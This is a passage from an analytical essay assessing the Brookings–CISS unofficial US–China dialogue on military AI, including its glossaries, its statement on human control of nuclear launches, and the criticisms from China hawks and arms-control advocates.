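Xiao was a little bolder in September, writing that Beijing had not publicly set out a clear agenda for the new official talks and had left the United States to shape much of the discussion. A loyal adviser might make the same kind of criticism, because Xiao was asking the government to pursue its existing policy more effectively.

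This test covers only one newspaper commentary and a handful of essays, all in English. MERICS warns that Chinese writing aimed at foreigners is more likely to be deliberately managed. The results suggest that CISS researchers can add detail and propose new steps but don't publicly oppose their government, at least on AI.

Published writing can't show how CISS scholars talk in private. Someone who repeats official phrases in print may speak frankly when there is no text for a superior to object to. One analyst in the Hoover interviews, however, had given up on track two because the Chinese said nothing interesting "even in private conversations". The dialogue's crisis games may have drawn out franker views, since it is harder to prepare talking points for an accident someone else has invented. Notes from both teams would help settle this, but neither has published any.

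### The American side's ties

The American team is close to its government too, since it includes former officials and briefs serving ones. American think tanks supply new administrations with staff, so researchers who want a government job have a reason to be careful about what they say. Rolland notes that Brookings has also taken foreign government money, including more than $14 million from Qatar in 2013.

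But Brookings does not answer to a party committee that can veto its meetings, and its researchers can attack American policy in public. Hass did so over the Geneva talks, though this was easier in 2026, when Biden was out of office. Nobody at CISS seems to have said anything similar about the Chinese delegation.

The American participants' ties to their government also depend on who wins elections. Fu's party has governed China throughout her career, but Kahl's most recent government job was in an administration that left office in January 2025. Since then, Chinese participants have had their own reason to doubt how much the Americans could tell them about what the US government would do next.

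## What the dialogue has delivered, and the objections of hawks and arms-control advocates

After fourteen rounds, the Brookings–CISS dialogue has published a few points of agreement, two glossaries of AI terms, and some reports and essays. China hawks and arms-control advocates can both criticize that record for nearly opposite reasons.

Hass and Kahl reported the points of agreement in an April 2024 article for Brookings. Besides human control over nuclear launches, the teams agreed that militaries should use AI-enabled weapons in line with international law, especially the rules of distinction (attacking only military targets) and proportionality, and with "appropriate human oversight or control." Neither team had to move far from its government's position to accept this. China had told UN negotiators in 2022 that autonomous weapons must follow the same legal rules, and a Pentagon directive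 already required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

Members of both delegations also wrote about military AI in Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. But the glossaries took the most joint work and best show what the two teams could and couldn't agree on.

### One list of terms, two sets of definitions

The American team published its half, Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), that August, then added nine terms in March 2025 and one more in January 2026. The Chinese half began with CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), which has 26 entries.

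The two sides have described this work differently. Xiao and Zhu wrote in April 2024 that it had produced "consensus on 25 terms," although the teams still disagreed about how to distinguish autonomy from intelligence. Hass and Kahl wrote the same month that, for the first six terms, the teams had compared the definitions their governments used rather than looking for shared ones. Xu (2025) later called the result a "shared glossary" in the China Daily article *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use*.

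Hass and Kahl's description fits the published documents much better. The original American glossary and the Chinese one cover almost the same 26 terms in the same order, but each team wrote its own definitions. The teams later proposed 20 terms about AI risks in Munich and also gave "their respective definitions" for nine of them, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Xiao and Zhu may have meant that the teams agreed on which terms to define.

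A few definitions nearly match, such as those for "unmanned system," but the entries for autonomous weapons are very different. The American experts used the Pentagon's definition, which covers any weapon that, once activated, can choose and attack targets without further input from an operator, even if an operator can override it.

The Chinese entry doesn't define autonomous weapons at all. It quotes China's 2022 paper for the UN talks, which proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulating "acceptable" ones. Another entry lists five features of an unacceptable weapon:

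- it is lethal;
- no human intervenes at any point in its mission;
- nobody can stop it once it has started;
- it kills regardless of the conditions, the situation or the target;
- it learns and expands its functions in ways that people can't predict.

An acceptable weapon must stay under human control and let people intervene at any time.

Suppose a drone searches for enemy radars and attacks any it finds, while an operator watches and can call it off. This is an autonomous weapon under the American definition, but probably an acceptable one under the Chinese criteria. If the operator loses the ability to call it off, the drone is no longer acceptable, but it isn't clearly unacceptable either. The Chinese paper implies that a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, and this drone attacks only radars and doesn't learn. If the two governments discussed a ban on autonomous weapons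 without noticing this difference, the Americans would be thinking of a broad class of weapons and the Chinese of a very narrow one.

This is useful to find out before a negotiation. The point is also to understand "why we define things differently," as Dong Ting of CISS told the 2025 Brookings webinar.

The entries on "meaningful human control" also differ. The CISS group noted that this is not an official military term and said that, in its view, a person should confirm the target and then confirm again before the strike. The American entry calls for informed operators and well-tested weapons but doesn't explicitly require anyone to confirm each strike. The Chinese scholars went further here than their government's five criteria. Their working group included two professors from the National University of Defense Technology, which the Chinese military runs, so at least some people inside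 that system have worked through the differences.

Neither glossary has any official standing. The American experts state that none of their definitions is authoritative and that official policy will replace them.

### The hawks' strategic case

China hawks argue that Beijing uses AI talks to gain time, information or American restraint while giving up nothing it values. Chris McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that the Chinese government sees safety talks as a way to get technology it needs to catch up. He says the US sent leading technical experts to the 2024 Geneva meeting, while China sent diplomats who complained about American limits on chip exports.

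Richard Weitz of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, gave a similar account in *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (China-US Focus, 2024). He wrote that the Chinese delegation tried to reverse the export limits and proposed joint research projects.

Ahead of the May 2026 summit, McGuire put China about eight months behind the US in AI and judged that its leaders worried more about falling further behind than about terrorists misusing a model. If so, they will refuse any agreement that slows them down, and would probably break one if they signed it, because nobody could check whether they were complying. McGuire therefore favors holding narrow talks on safety while tightening export controls until the American lead reaches 18 to 24 months. China would then have a reason to want limits on American AI and to fear being caught cheating.

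*AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, uses two treaties to warn against signing any agreement. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of battleship fleets, but Japan withdrew in 1934 and built without restriction, after other navies had spent years planning around the limits. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons but secretly built a huge program. The institute thinks AI would be even harder to police because a research program that keeps to an agreement looks the same as one that breaks it.

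Members of Congress have made simpler versions of the argument. The House Select Committee on China's *The US Must Win the AI Race* describes AI as the central technology in "a new Cold War." In WEMU's *A look at Trump's goals for his summit in China* (2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, said that trust had to come from measuring whether China had kept earlier agreements. In The Star's *US House foreign affairs chair warns AI sales to China could make* (2026), Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, answered a question about how to approach AI talks by comparing AI to military technology that the US doesn't sell because "we want to be ahead."

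The disagreement crosses party lines. Semafor reported that Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, worried that talks would lead to intellectual property theft, while Senator James Lankford, a Republican, supported them.

These arguments are about official talks, and only some apply to the Brookings–CISS dialogue. The dialogue's points of agreement and glossaries contain no request that the US slow AI development or relax export controls. The American glossary is built largely from public documents, so it gave Beijing little it couldn't already have found.

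The hawks have a stronger case when they say that China has given up very little. A government that wants to control its own nuclear weapons loses nothing by promising not to let a machine launch them. China would give up almost as little under its proposed ban on autonomous weapons, since few armies would want a weapon that they couldn't stop and that killed without regard to the target. McGuire calls the human-control statement sensible but thinks nuclear weapons are "likely a class of one," the only case where both countries would give up the advantages of AI. The Shenzhen agreement of November 2026 could prove this wrong, but not until the governments publish its terms.

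### What Washington might learn

Several former American officials believe that the US also gains information from talks, a reason for dialogue that even a hawk could accept. Jeannette Chu, the senior export-control official at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) that talking is "how we get visibility into where China is going" with AI, including its failures and vulnerabilities.

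Chu was discussing official talks, while Weitz was more hopeful about unofficial ones. In 2024 Weitz predicted that the most productive discussions of AI and military security would probably take place in track two, as long as participants focused on practice instead of principles. Weitz especially valued simulations of AI-related conflicts, which the Brookings–CISS teams have run for years.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up to examine the security risks of trade with China, also seems to think there is something to learn. In July 2026 its members made their first official trip to China since 2019 and discussed AI, among other subjects, with Chinese officials, think tanks and others (USCC, *U.S.-China Commission Returns from Fact-Finding Trip to China*, 2026).

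It is harder to say how much the Brookings team has learned, because anything valuable would be in private notes or briefings. The public record supports the modest claim that the Americans now know which Chinese definitions are likely to cause trouble and have watched Chinese experts respond to hypothetical crises.

McGuire's alternative also has a drawback, because it depends on the American lead growing. In October, China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) cited a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models were about 3 percent behind American ones on benchmark scores, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. Benchmark percentages can't be converted into months, and McGuire would blame loopholes in the export controls. But if the gap keeps closing, the United States may never reach the position of strength he wants it to wait for.

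### What the human-control statement leaves out

Arms-control advocates want agreed limits that can be checked and are preferably binding. The human-control statement is the closest the two governments have come to such limits on AI and nuclear weapons, and it took what CNAS (2026) called "a year of grinding diplomacy." It is a political affirmation, not a treaty, and gives neither country a way to inspect the other's systems. Weitz had warned months earlier that parallel statements of this kind would be hard to verify or enforce.

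The pledge also covers only the decision to launch. An AI system could read satellite and radar data and wrongly report that missiles are on their way, and a president with a few minutes to decide could order a launch. Both countries would have kept their word because a human made the decision, even though the machine's mistake caused the war.

Qi Haotian, one of the Chinese contributors to the June 2026 collection by Xiao and colleagues, sees the same gap. Qi writes that the difficulty goes beyond "controlling the button" because militaries are building AI into many parts of the systems that inform and carry out such decisions. Qi also raises a danger that the statement doesn't address, which is that AI could help one country find and destroy the other's nuclear forces, and a country that feared this might be tempted to use its weapons before it lost them.

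The two governments are no closer to binding rules on other weapons. Washington wrote a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which more than 50 other governments supported by mid-2024, but China declined to sign. Beijing prefers to negotiate rules through the UN, but in its 2022 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, it warned that general bans might undermine countries' legitimate defense. The Pentagon's directive requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before the military develops or fields them. That is a real safeguard, but the US can change the directive at any time.

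CISS isn't pressing for a treaty either. Sun Chenghao thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, and advises the two governments to build on the principles they share "rather than rushing into substantive military dialogues." Sun has practical reasons, since verification is difficult and trust is low. But an arms-control advocate could reply that trust has been low since the dialogue began, and that verification is supposed to make agreements possible between countries that don't trust each other.

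### Edelman's defense

In the July 2026 Brookings podcast, Edelman answered by pointing to the deniability that attracts governments to track two. He said such talks explore "not policies, but ideas" about where policies might overlap. He compared this with a UN group of cybersecurity experts in which he took part for years. The experts tried to anticipate where policy was going and write down common understandings, and governments were then free to walk away. Hass added that progress had been "very jagged," with some rounds that seemed to achieve nothing and others that achieved a lot.

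On this view, it makes little sense to blame the dialogue for not producing a treaty. Some experienced negotiators would not yet seek one even from the official talks. When asked at a Brookings event in October 2026 whether arms control was a suitable framework for AI, James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, replied, "The short answer is no." He said the countries see the risks differently and lack the data such negotiations need, so standards and guidelines are more realistic. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, also want to limit the official talks to exchanging technical practices.

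Edelman's defense is reasonable, but if governments may ignore every idea and any round may be one of the slow ones, almost no result would count against the dialogue. An older series with stated goals and a published review gives a better idea of what to expect.

### Fifteen years of nuclear talks

*On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China* (Santoro and Gromoll, 2020) reviews a track 1.5 dialogue on nuclear weapons that began in 2004. A Pentagon agency paid for nearly all of it, and the participants usually met twice a year, in Beijing and Hawaii. The Americans wanted to learn how China thought about nuclear weapons and to prepare the way for official talks.

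The Chinese participants arrived at the early meetings with prepared talking points, and it took three to five years for the two sides to trust each other enough to talk openly. They needed four or five years to agree on what basic concepts meant. The Chinese participants understood "deterrence" as something close to blackmail, and suspected that "strategic stability" meant keeping China from rising.

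Then the talks became more useful. Chinese participants began to disagree with one another in front of the Americans. Officers from China's missile forces had at first stayed away and later sat silently along the wall, but now they moved to the table and presented papers. Exercises and small groups got people to speak more freely. The Chinese side learned more in total, but much of it was already public, while the Americans heard things they couldn't have read anywhere. Santoro and Gromoll concluded that both countries had benefited.

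The two presidents agreed in 2006 to hold official talks, but no sustained talks followed. By the mid-2010s several Chinese participants openly supported official talks, and one admitted that Beijing "was not listening to us." But the Chinese side also began to argue that official talks were unnecessary because the unofficial ones were going so well. The Americans suspended the unofficial talks in 2019, after China failed to host its rounds and started sending less senior people.

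Both reviewers had taken part in the meetings, Santoro had helped organize them, and the same Pentagon agency sponsored the review. These ties gave them reasons to be generous, which makes their verdict of "mixed success" believable, especially the part about failure. Santoro later concluded in *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues* that unofficial talks should be "neither sideshows to, nor substitutes for" official ones. His organization still runs track-two nuclear talks with China. Participants in a January 2026 roundtable about those talks discussed subjects including the two countries' different priorities on arms control and transparency (JIIA's *CDAST Roundtable on U.S.-China Nuclear and Strategic Issues* (2026)).

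By this standard, the time the Brookings and CISS teams spent on definitions looks normal, and possibly well spent. The AI dialogue has also avoided the nuclear series' worst failure, since official talks on AI have begun. It may not deserve much credit for this, because McGuire, a critic of Beijing, writes that the Chinese government had long wanted a dialogue on AI safety. The nuclear series had one clear advantage because serving Chinese officers attended and spoke, whereas the named military members of the CISS team are retired officers and academics.

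### Two different tests

The dialogue does fairly well by the hawks' test, which is whether the US has gained from it or at least not lost. It has put no limits on American AI, and its published work reveals little that China couldn't already read. The US has gained some knowledge of Chinese thinking, though outsiders can't measure this benefit. The talks still risk influencing the American participants, but the strategic harm to the US appears to be low.

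The dialogue fails an arms-control advocate's test, which is whether any dangerous use of AI is now off limits and whether anyone could detect a violation. The only principle from its list that both presidents have clearly adopted is human control over nuclear weapons, and it is uncertain how much the dialogue contributed to that. The glossaries could help someone draft a better agreement, but nobody has yet used them for one.

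Both hawks and arms-control advocates would like more verification. Moolenaar wants to judge China by whether it keeps its agreements, and the human-control statement contains no commitment he could measure. But the dialogue meets the hawks' standard largely because it binds nobody, which is also why the advocates find it inadequate. If the dialogue one day led to a treaty that kept AI out of nuclear warning systems, the advocates would have what they wanted, but the R Street Institute would advise Washington not to sign it.
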